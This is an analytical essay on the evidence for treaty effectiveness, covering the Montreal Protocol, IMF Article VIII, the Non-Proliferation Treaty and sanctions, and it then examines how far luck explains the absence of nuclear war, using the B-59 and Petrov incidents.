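Economists call the ozone layer a pure public good because everyone benefits from its protection, including countries that do nothing. Each country therefore has a reason to let others do the work, but it may still make some cuts alone if its own benefit exceeds its own cost. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, asked whether countries made the CFC cuts of the late 1980s voluntarily in this way. In their theory, each country chooses the cut that suits it best, given what the others are doing, and richer countries choose larger cuts.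 They found that cuts did rise with national income, almost in proportion. Sandler and Murdoch's earlier version of the work, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, reports that income and two measures of national preferences explain most of the differences between countries. On this reading, the treaty's members would have made the cuts without it.

Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that most of the emission figures were estimates that the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, had used to fill gaps in the data. These figures showed larger cuts than countries themselves reported to the UN Environment Programme. Wagner argues that the way the institute filled the gaps may have created the link with income. Estimating a country's missing emissions partly from its income makes the estimates move with income, whatever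 the country did.

Murdoch and Sandler (2009) reply in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* that these were the figures policymakers had at the time, so they are the right ones for studying policymakers' choices. That is a reasonable argument for using the figures to represent what each government believed about the others, but a poor one for using them to measure what each government did.

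Even with perfect data, the test would be weak. Richer countries might also make larger cuts under a treaty that worked, because negotiators often ask more of those who can afford it. The link with income is therefore a hoop test, which the self-interest explanation passes but the explanation that the treaty worked could pass too. The treaty may also have caused cuts before it took effect in 1989, because companies and governments expected it to bind them.

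Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the CFC emissions over time that countries would choose separately with those they would choose together, and concluded that the treaty did have an effect. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, studied which countries ratified, using a model in which one country's decision can depend on another's, and rejected the idea that countries were free riding. Murdoch also co-wrote the paper that doubted the treaty's effect. Those two papers' findings are compatible, because a country that cuts emissions for its own reasons is not free riding and may not need a treaty.

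### Trade rules and the fund for poorer countries

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the Protocol did more than formalize what countries already planned to do, because it changed what each country would gain by joining. From 1990 its members could not import CFCs from countries outside it. Later bans covered exports of CFCs to those countries and imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose more trade as more countries joined.

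In a simple version of this argument, a country joins if

t × s ≥ c,

where *s* is the members' share of world trade, *t* is what the country would lose if every trading partner shut it out, and *c* is the cost of giving up CFCs beyond the country's own benefit. Take an invented country with *t* = 5 and *c* = 2. It stays out while members have less than 40% of world trade and joins once they have more. The Protocol could not take effect until countries with two-thirds of world CFC use had ratified it. If they also had about two-thirds of world trade, the loss from staying out would be 3.3, comfortably above the cost. The United States would have joined at any level of membership, because its *c* was negative.

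A country with *c* = 4 would still stay out. China and India were in something like this position. Their people were about to buy hundreds of millions of refrigerators, and the rich countries had caused nearly all the damage. In London in 1990, the members set up the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of poorer countries. They promised $160 million for the first three years, and $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In the formula, a payment worth 1 lowers *c* to 3, and the same trade threat is then enough to make the country join.

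The trade rules' effect is hard to test because nearly every country joined, leaving few outsiders to punish. The best evidence is what governments said and did when they changed their minds. South Korea had planned to expand its CFC production but joined in 1992, after the trade rules put its exports at risk. China and India provide evidence that the fund mattered, because they said in advance that they wanted money and joined soon after the members promised it. But both also faced the trade rules, so their decisions can't show how much the fund and the rules each contributed.

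Governments still support the fund. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

### How the limits tightened

The members agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 to end it in rich countries by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The Protocol made such changes easier than most treaties do. Members review the science regularly, and a two-thirds majority can speed up the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers. The new schedule binds every member without further ratification.

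Substitutes arrived faster than most people had expected. In 1986 Du Pont said it could develop them in about five years if rules created a market, and it restarted its research. Electronics companies found they could clean many circuit boards with water, or avoid cleaning them at all.

These falling costs create a consistency problem of the kind Fearon describes. Companies developed substitutes for CFCs largely because they expected rules, so anyone who says that countries would have given up CFCs anyway because substitutes became cheap has to explain who would otherwise have paid for the research and why. The argument could still hold, since companies might have expected American rules even without a treaty.

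### Several worlds without a treaty

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated what would have happened to the ozone layer without the Montreal Protocol. Their model combined the atmosphere's chemistry, winds and temperature, and assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. In summer at northern middle latitudes, the radiation that causes sunburn more than doubled. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that, without the protocol, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013.

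The chemistry in these simulations passes Levy's test of facts and theory, because scientists have checked it against measurements of the real atmosphere. But the simulations also assume that CFC production grows 3% a year until 2065, which means that no government reacts even after half of the ozone has disappeared. That is very hard to believe, since some governments had already banned CFC spray cans in 1978 on the basis of a theory. So although the 67% is a good measure of how dangerous CFCs were, it is a poor estimate of what the treaty added.

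Some rough arithmetic shows how much the estimate depends on what we assume would have happened without the rule. Developing countries accounted for about 15% of CFC use in 1986. Actual production in 2000 was about a tenth of its 1986 level. The 7% growth rate used below is a guess.

| Imagined world without the treaty | CFC production in 2000 (1986 = 100) | Reduction due to the treaty |
|---|---|---|
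| Production grows 3% a year everywhere | 151 | 141 |
| Rich countries halve theirs, and it grows 7% a year elsewhere | 81 | 71 |
| Rich countries stop, and it grows 7% a year elsewhere | 39 | 29 |

Even in the last row, where the rich countries make all their cuts without a treaty, the treaty removes about three-quarters of what would have remained. So Murdoch and Sandler could be right about the rich countries' early cuts, and the treaty could still have mattered a great deal, because most of its separate effect would have been in countries that joined later. The last figure may be too high, because production outside the rich countries would have grown more slowly if substitutes had become cheap there.

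The calculation assumes that no treaty was ever signed. A smaller change to history would be for the Montreal conference of September 1987 to break down, which nearly happened, since the Americans and Europeans were still arguing in the final days. The United States would probably have regulated CFCs by itself, and members of Congress wanted to restrict imports from countries that did not. The NASA panel would still have reported in March 1988. A year later, the European Community decided to end CFC use by 2000. Governments would very likely have resumed negotiations by 1989 or 1990, so the most plausible result of failure in Montreal is a delay of two or three years. The trade rules might also have been weaker, because negotiators would have had to write them in a hurry.

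### Illegal CFC-11

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFCs, apart from small exemptions. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling much more slowly than it should have been. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012, and concluded that someone was probably making it again.

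In 2019 another team, led by Matthew Rigby, used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Investigators from a campaign group had found factories there that used CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some offenders. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the increase.

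Three decades after the Protocol, some companies still preferred CFC-11 and broke the law to get it, even though substitutes were on sale everywhere. Without the rule, more companies would presumably have used it. So the rule was still needed despite falling costs, at least for foam.

The episode also differs from the Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which outsiders could not confirm for many years. CFC-11 mixes into the air worldwide, so scientists in other countries can detect cheating without the cheater's permission. They found the source partly because they happened to have stations downwind. At the Kigali meeting, governments discussed adding stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how to run them. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty now controls, because the amount in the atmosphere does not match what countries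 report.

### The record in 2026

Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The 2022 scientific assessment, published by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, 2025). The executive summary of the next assessment has been published, and the full report is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

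Recovery could come later than the 2022 dates. Research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) suggests that space debris and emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials for other products could delay it by up to a decade. The treaty allows this use on the assumption that little escapes.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles, because the winds that trap cold air over Antarctica were unusually strong. NOAA (2026) quotes Newman's estimate that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. This is an excellent counterfactual because it changes only the level of these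 chemicals, keeps the weather the same, needs only one step of inference and relies on tested chemistry. But it estimates the effect of having less chlorine and bromine in the air, and it is harder to estimate how much of that reduction came from the treaty.

The members have since extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs. HFCs do not harm ozone, but they warm the climate. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and nearly all members have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The treaty has therefore helped to replace HFCs too, but some countries limited them before joining the amendment, so we again have to estimate what countries would have done without it.

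### Which ozone lessons survive

The best-supported lesson is that a treaty can speed up and widen a change whose costs are already falling. The evidence for widening is stronger, because the trade rules and the fund gave poorer countries new reasons to join. Speed is harder to show, because the United States and the main producers had reasons to act quickly after March 1988 even without a treaty. The expectation of rules also helped bring costs down, so they might have fallen less without it.

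A second lesson, that governments should start with a modest agreement and tighten it later, may be right, but these cases don't establish it. The ozone talks went from a convention without limits to a near-total ban in seven years. The climate talks began with a similar convention in 1992 but have produced nothing as strict.

We can learn much less from the ozone record about rules that require rivals to give up an advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, when they had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads between them, but neither country's security depended on CFCs. The largest American producer hoped to sell the substitutes. The protocol let the Soviet Union finish factories already in its five-year plan and count their output towards its limit. A country that secretly kept making CFCs would have gained cheaper refrigerators and foam,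 which would not have threatened its rivals.

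## Separate a treaty's effect from the kind of state that joins

The United States would have benefited from cutting CFCs even if no other country had, so its compliance with the Montreal Protocol is weak evidence that the treaty changed its behavior. The same problem, which researchers call self-selection, affects every treaty that governments are free to refuse. States tend to sign treaties that require what they already plan to do, so high compliance may only reflect which states joined.

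### Easy pieces and hard ones

In the early 1990s several scholars of international law, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, argued that states keep most of their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They thought that when governments do break a rule, it is usually because the text was unclear, the government lacked the means to comply, or circumstances had changed. They therefore favored help and openness over sanctions.

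In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied with an analogy. A school board member wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals did any harm. She counts the mistakes at 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a district that kept its rehearsals, and finds about the same number. But the orchestras with less practice may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so high compliance doesn't by itself show that a treaty changed their behavior.

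Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries each start with a tariff of 100%. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies, and the temptation grows with the size of the cut. A threat to bring back high tariffs for two rounds is enough to protect a cut of 5%. Even a threat never to cooperate again can't protect a cut of more than about 37%. States can thus comply with shallow treaties under almost no enforcement, but this doesn't show that they would do the same with deep ones.

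### An invented treaty that does nothing

Imagine a world of 100 countries where joining a treaty against some weapon changes no country's behaviour. Eighty countries have no interest in the weapon and never try to build it. The other 20 are tempted, and half of them will try. Nearly all the uninterested countries sign, since they give up nothing they want, but only four of the tempted ones do.

| | Joined | Stayed out |
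|---|---|---|
| Uninterested countries | 76, with no programmes | 4, with no programmes |
| Tempted countries | 4, with 2 programmes | 16, with 8 programmes |
| **All countries** | 2 programmes in 80 (2.5%) | 8 programmes in 20 (40%) |

Outsiders start weapons programmes 16 times as often as members, although the treaty has no effect. Half of the tempted countries start one, among members and outsiders alike, and anyone who could see which countries were tempted would notice this. But governments hide whether they are tempted, and the tempted ones have the most reason to.

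The raw comparison also barely distinguishes a treaty that works from one that has no effect. If joining halved the chance that a tempted country starts a programme, members would start one instead of two, and the gap between outsiders and members would grow only from 37.5 to 38.75 percentage points.

### Constrain or screen?

A treaty constrains its members if joining makes them behave better, but only screens them if it separates states that would have behaved well anyway from the rest. Political scientists have debated which of these Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty does. Members that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions with foreigners. The IMF doesn't directly reward members for accepting or punish them for declining.

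Between 1967 and 1997, countries that had accepted the rule restricted payments in 26% of years, compared with 76% for countries that had not. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, controlled for economic growth, trade conditions and other measurable differences and still found that accepting the rule made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments.

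von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares this kind of study with a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. She found that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years *before* they signed. The IMF generally encouraged a country to sign only once it had removed most of its restrictions. Countries that would eventually sign also restricted payments less than those that never did, even long before they signed. When she used a statistical model that allows for unmeasured differences, such as a government's commitment to open markets, the effect shrank to about 13 points. She concluded that the legal promise had little force of its own.

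Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract states that already mean to comply and constrain them after they join. A government that means to comply is more likely to join, and once it has joined, it risks its reputation if it cheats in a crisis. The treaty may even have caused part of the early clean-up, if governments lifted restrictions so that they could sign. Simmons and Hopkins also showed that self-selection explained little of the fall from 27 points to 13. Von Stein's model gave about 16 points even without its correction for self-selection, so most of the fall came from other choices, such as how to treat the passage of time.

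Simmons and Hopkins then used matching, pairing new signatories with non-signatories that had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years and were similar in other measured ways. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43. But Simmons and Hopkins could match only about two-thirds of the signatories. Those they matched had barely changed before signing, so the analysis seems to have excluded many of the early reformers behind von Stein's objection.

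Matching also cannot adjust for differences that nobody measured. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, give an example from an experiment on whether phone calls persuade people to vote. Two researchers used matching to compare people on the call list with people not on it, though nobody in either group had been phoned. Those on the list voted 5.6 percentage points less often. Being listed could not itself have lowered turnout, so the matching had missed some difference between the groups. Braumoeller and colleagues reanalysed the IMF data with a more flexible model that allows for unmeasured differences, and concluded that both sides were partly right, because the rule both screened states and constrained them. The constraining effect was smaller than Simmons had first estimated but lasted much longer.

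The apparent effect of the same rule, estimated from much the same data, is 50, 27, 24 or 13 points, depending on how the researcher accounts for which states joined.

### Fewer bombs than Kennedy feared

At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them in 1963, and nine have them today. Defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty often credit it with the difference between Kennedy's figures and today's nine, which is 6 to 16 countries.

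A forecast is a weak baseline, because if it was too high, whatever happened next looks like a success. Kennedy was also arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. American intelligence analysts were calmer. In a roundtable on his book about American policy (Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019, *Roundtable XI-9*), the political scientist Nicholas Miller cites an official estimate from 1963 that India would probably not start a weapons programme just because China tested a bomb. China tested one a year later, and the next estimate put the chance of an Indian programme above even. The treaty would get much less credit if measured against the 1963 estimate than against Kennedy's forecast.

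Comparing members with outsiders is worse. Only four members of the United Nations have never joined the treaty. One is South Sudan, and the other three, India, Israel and Pakistan, have the bomb. Those three stayed out largely because they wanted to keep the option of building one. Other objectors joined late. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. Argentina built a secret uranium enrichment plant, agreed on mutual inspections with Brazil in 1991, and joined only in 1995. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991. Like many of the IMF's members, these countries changed course before they joined.

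*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, divides the treaty's members into three types. Some never wanted nuclear weapons and joined willingly. Some wanted them but joined under pressure, and inspectors then got in their way. In the third type, one government joined and a later one regretted it. Iran, which joined under the Shah in 1970, may be an example. The treaty constrains only the second and third types, but all three look alike in the data, and governments of the second type will claim they never wanted nuclear weapons. According to the essay, the treaty's effect may therefore be impossible to isolate.

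### Comparing members with similar outsiders

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the most serious attempt to do this. Of the 13 earlier statistical studies it reviews, six found that members were less likely to seek or get nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. Few of the 13 could show whether joining was a cause.

Their unit is the country-year, one country in one year. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, and used that estimate and other measurements as a proxy for how much it wanted nuclear weapons. They then paired members with outsiders that were similar on these measures, as Simmons and Hopkins had done with the IMF's members. Among the matched pairs, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for outsiders, nearly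 six times as high.

A hidden difference could produce the same ratio even if the treaty had no effect, but it would have to be nearly six times as common among the outsiders as among the members paired with them, and to raise the chance of a programme at least sixfold. (The statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues used this reasoning in 1959, when some people suggested that an inherited trait caused both smoking and lung cancer.) A strong private wish for the bomb easily meets the second condition, since governments without one hardly ever try to build it. The first condition is harder to meet, because something like 30% of the outsiders and 5% of the members would still have to have that wish after the matching. That is possible, because governments conceal such wishes, but the matching must then have failed badly. CSIS reports that Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks also suggest that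 a hidden difference would have to be large.

Governments keep weapons programmes secret, so researchers disagree about which countries had one and when it began, and moving a few dates can change a study's result. Since nearly every country had joined by the late 1990s, most of the usable comparisons must come from the treaty's first 25 years. Those comparisons can't show how members would behave now if the treaty collapsed.

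### Who else might deserve the credit

Given Fuhrmann and Lupu's result, the treaty probably had some effect. The result does not establish how much of the remaining restraint had other causes, and each of the main alternative explanations fits some countries well.

| Rival explanation | A country it fits |
|---|---|
| Lack of interest | Ireland campaigned at the United Nations for a treaty of this kind years before one existed |
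| American protection | West Germany renounced making nuclear weapons in 1954, fifteen years before it signed |
| American pressure | South Korea ratified in 1975 but went on trying to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium until Washington made it stop |
| Cost and difficulty | Libya tried for decades, bought parts on the black market and never came close to a bomb |
| Limits on exports | Pakistan lost its French plutonium plant after the main suppliers tightened their rules |

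South Korea is the most instructive of these cases because it kept working towards a bomb after joining the treaty, until American threats stopped it.

The explanations are also hard to separate in principle. Fuhrmann suggests that the treaty made sanctions easier to justify because it set out what members may not do. If so, a researcher who subtracts the effect of American pressure also subtracts part of the treaty's effect. Coe adds that the treaty came from a deal between the United States and the Soviet Union. If the United States had let its friends have the bomb, the Soviet Union would have let its own friends have it too, so both governments did better by denying it to everyone else. On that account, their shared interest caused both the treaty and much of the pressure behind it.

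### Sanctions that never had to happen

Studying only the visible cases can also make a policy look weaker than it is. US sanctions on countries with nuclear weapons programmes, for example, look like a failure because they stopped the programme in only 3 of 22 cases (14%), according to Saunders and colleagues.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that sanctions tend to fail when imposed because the threat of them has already deterred the countries they would hurt most. After Congress wrote the penalties into law in the late 1970s, governments could anticipate them. Countries that relied on the United States for trade, aid or troops had a great deal to lose, so they did not start nuclear weapons programs. Those that started anyway were mostly isolated countries that had already decided they could live with sanctions. Fuhrmann compares this to speeding fines,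 which mainly deter drivers who never get one.

Suppose 30 countries would build a bomb if nobody threatened them with sanctions. Twenty depend on the United States and ten do not. Under a credible threat of sanctions, 18 of the dependent countries never begin a weapons programme. The other two misjudge the threat, begin, suffer sanctions and give up. The ten independent countries begin, suffer sanctions and carry on. A researcher who studies only the 12 countries under sanctions will find that sanctions worked in 17% of cases. But the threat kept 20 of the 30 from building a bomb, and a government that dropped it as useless could expect 18 more programmes.

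Sanctions sometimes work after a country has started its programme, if it did not expect them or expected milder ones. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the American sanctions laws existed. Iran and Iraq may have expected sanctions from only one country, but they faced them from many.

Successes that nobody can see are easy to invent, so this argument needs a prediction that could fail. Miller predicts that programmes should have become rare among countries that depended on the United States once the threat became credible. He tested this on countries between 1950 and 2000 and found that only insulated regimes have pursued the bomb since the late 1970s. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of him, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. The link with dependence also holds when his models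 control for membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The timing is less convincing because the main exporters of nuclear technology began restricting sales in the same years, as Julia Macdonald points out in the roundtable. Another reviewer, Jayita Sarkar, lists the exceptions Washington made. The Carter administration waived the rules to send India reactor fuel, and in the 1980s the United States gave military aid to Pakistan, which was building a bomb. These exceptions should have made the threat deter fewer countries, although India and Pakistan already had programmes and were useful to Washington for other reasons.

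### What 2025 and 2026 added to the record

According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, only North Korea left the treaty in fifty years, and no country succeeded in making nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. However, North Korea secretly separated plutonium while it was still a member and tested a bomb three years after it left.

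Iran has strained this record more than any other member since. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared it in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the inspectors, and in September the United Nations restored sanctions on Iran.

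If Iran never builds a bomb, a future dataset may count it as one more member that stayed within the treaty, although sanctions and air raids may be the reason. Other governments may also compare Iran, which was bombed while a member, with North Korea, which left the treaty and was not bombed.

The threat of sanctions gives a government little reason to stop pursuing nuclear weapons unless it believes that stopping will bring relief. The United States withdrew from its 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored the sanctions that the agreement had lifted. Miller (2019) urged the United States to make relief prompt and meaningful, and to put nuclear restraint ahead of its other disputes.

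Doubts about American protection may eventually help show whether alliances have done more than the treaty, or plain lack of interest, to keep countries from seeking nuclear weapons. In March 2025 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should consider options involving nuclear weapons. If American guarantees weaken over the next decade and protected countries such as Poland, Japan and South Korea still start no nuclear weapons programmes, the treaty or lack of interest will look more important than the alliances. The alliances will look more important if several of these countries do start programmes.

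The nuclear powers' half of the bargain, negotiating disarmament, has also weakened. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

### "Only one multilateral option"

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare ways of governing powerful technologies with military uses. They find "only one multilateral option with a strong historical precedent", a non-proliferation regime combined with norms about use. They add that such a regime might work less well for AI and that it is too soon to say which option is most feasible.

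The nuclear nonproliferation regime shows that governments can agree on such a regime and keep it going for decades. The evidence that it works is fair but weaker. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate and Miller's findings both suggest real restraint, but they don't separate the treaty's effect from that of American threats and of differences between states that the matching missed. This is also a single regime, and one success is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%.

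Norms about the use of nuclear weapons need evidence separate from the Non-Proliferation Treaty's record. The treaty does not forbid anyone to use the weapons, and it can't explain why nobody had used them in war for 23 years before it opened for signature.

"Only" is the most doubtful word in the claim. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. One is the 1993 ban on chemical weapons, which applies to all its members alike. By 2023 they had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, though Syria used chemical weapons after joining. Emery-Xu and colleagues can exclude this ban because they are looking for limits on weapons with no ready substitute, and armies had other ways to do what gas did. That restriction is reasonable, but it rules out most of the other precedents, and it should apply equally to the non-proliferation regime. Many of the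 countries that gave up the bomb had a substitute in American protection. The five that were allowed to keep it have not given it up, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting a weapon they could not replace.

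## Allow for luck in how the case turned out

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, which would have astonished the experts of the late 1940s, according to Katzenstein (2025) in *The Missiles of 1962*. A dangerous arrangement can go 81 years without a disaster by luck, so this record doesn't prove that the treaties, the threat of retaliation and the technical safeguards around nuclear weapons work, though people often treat it as proof.

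### What 81 quiet years rule out

If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, *p*, and one year doesn't affect the next, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war is (1 − *p*)⁸¹. By the 5% convention used earlier for three successes in three attempts, the record rules out only yearly chances above about 3.6%.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
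|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.35% | 75% | 30% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

According to Katzenstein, the 0.35% is the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate of the risk of large-scale nuclear war. The record fits that estimate well, but it would also fit a yearly risk high enough to make nuclear war almost certain within a century. The record is strong evidence against the most pessimistic early fears, because a yearly risk of 10% would have left only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of 81 years without such a war.

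The chance of nuclear war was not the same every year. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, stress that it rises in crises, so much of the danger may have fallen in a few weeks of 1962. The 3.6% is therefore a limit on the average yearly chance since 1945, and the chance next year could be higher or lower than that average.

Baum and colleagues also compiled about 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but they did not rate how close each one came because experts disagree too much. They contrast a 2014 report that found many close calls with Bruno Tertrais's 2017 argument that no incident since the Second World War had come close. Historians still dispute the two most famous incidents.

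### The submarine near Cuba

In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, American forces who did not know about the torpedoes dropped practice depth charges to make one of the submarines, B-59, surface. In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire its nuclear torpedo and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, refused his consent.

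The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, published several of the Russian accounts. The journalist Alexander Mozgovoi published another, by B-59's radio intercept officer, Vadim Orlov, in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002).

| Account | Where the witness was | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Draft report by the submarine commanders, December 1962 | The commanders were on their own boats | No incident on B-59 |
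| Orlov, 2002 | On B-59, but not on its conning tower | Savitsky ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo, consulted Arkhipov and another officer, calmed down and decided to surface |
| Arkhipov, 1997 | On the conning tower | After B-59 surfaced, American searchlights and gunfire blinded and shocked Savitsky, who *could* have dived and thought he was at war |
| Ryurik Ketov, 2012 | Commanding another submarine | After B-59 surfaced, Savitsky called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the stairs and Arkhipov calmed him |

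The accounts disagree about whether Savitsky lost his temper before or after surfacing. Arkhipov was the only one of these witnesses on the tower, and he left out both the nuclear torpedo and his own role. The story's absence from the 1962 report means little, since the commanders tried to suppress it for almost 40 years. Together, the accounts make it fairly likely that a frightened captain called for the torpedo and that nobody passed on the order, but none describes Arkhipov vetoing a launch.

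The Archive concludes that Savitsky came close to using the weapon. Baum and colleagues cite a 2007 article by Svetlana Savranskaya, who later interviewed Ketov, for the view that the submarine was never close to launching it.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles. Katzenstein writes that Soviet protocol was to retaliate, and that Petrov broke his instructions by not reporting the alarm to his superiors.

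Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, disputes both points in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2022). He says the computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and that Petrov called his superiors to insist that this one was false. There were at least three more layers of assessment above him. The Soviet Union also had no policy of launching on warning alone. Even if everyone had believed the alarm, the most drastic step would have been a preliminary command to prepare the forces for retaliation, and no missile would have been launched until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil.

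Podvig thinks Petrov deserves the praise he received but did not literally save the world. His argument depends on Soviet leaders following their own procedures in a crisis, which nobody has been able to observe. He admits that we don't know what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

### Safeguards that held, or luck

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared two theories of such incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). High reliability theory holds that well-run organisations can control dangerous technology. Normal accident theory holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. According to Katzenstein, Sagan found strong evidence for both but chose normal accident theory because the organisations he studied resisted learning from their mistakes.

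In one of his examples, from 25 October 1962, a sentry at an air base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he took for an intruder, and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, the one for nuclear war, and pilots headed down the runway until an officer drove out to stop them. The danger came from the alarm system, a safeguard.

Kenneth Waltz, who debated Sagan in a 1995 book, argued that deterrence makes the chance of nuclear war close to zero. The historian Francis Gavin writes in *How Dangerous* (2020) that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis. Both can point out that the Wisconsin planes did stop.

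The 2014 report that Baum and colleagues cite, Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort*, concludes that the world has been lucky and that individuals often prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist who co-wrote it, has since argued that scholars neglect luck although generals and politicians acknowledge it. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he says scholars' work suffers from a "survivability bias". He also thinks this mistake matters because overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons "creates danger" (*The unbearable lightness of luck*, 2017). By contrast, *What Luck Has to Do With It*, Kalanyos's study of the 1983 war scare, finds that experiencing nuclear luck can make leaders more careful.

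Whether a near miss is evidence of danger or of good safeguards depends on details that short accounts usually omit:

| Detail | Points to safeguards | Points to luck |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped the incident | Equipment or people meant to stop it | A coincidence, or someone breaking the rules |
| Checks still remaining | Several | One or none |
| How the checks could fail | Separately | Together, for example because all relied on one screen |
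| What happened afterwards | The organisation repaired the fault | The organisation hid it |

On Ketov's account, B-59 belongs mostly in the right-hand column, because a man on a narrow stairway delayed the captain and the commanders then hid the episode. The 1983 alarm belongs mostly in the middle column on Podvig's account, because several checks remained and the defence minister had a "stern conversation" with the system's designer.

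The number of similar incidents also helps show how much an outcome depended on luck. In January 1961 an American bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb failed, and the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented an explosion. Katzenstein reports that the same type of switch failed more than twenty times over the next two decades.

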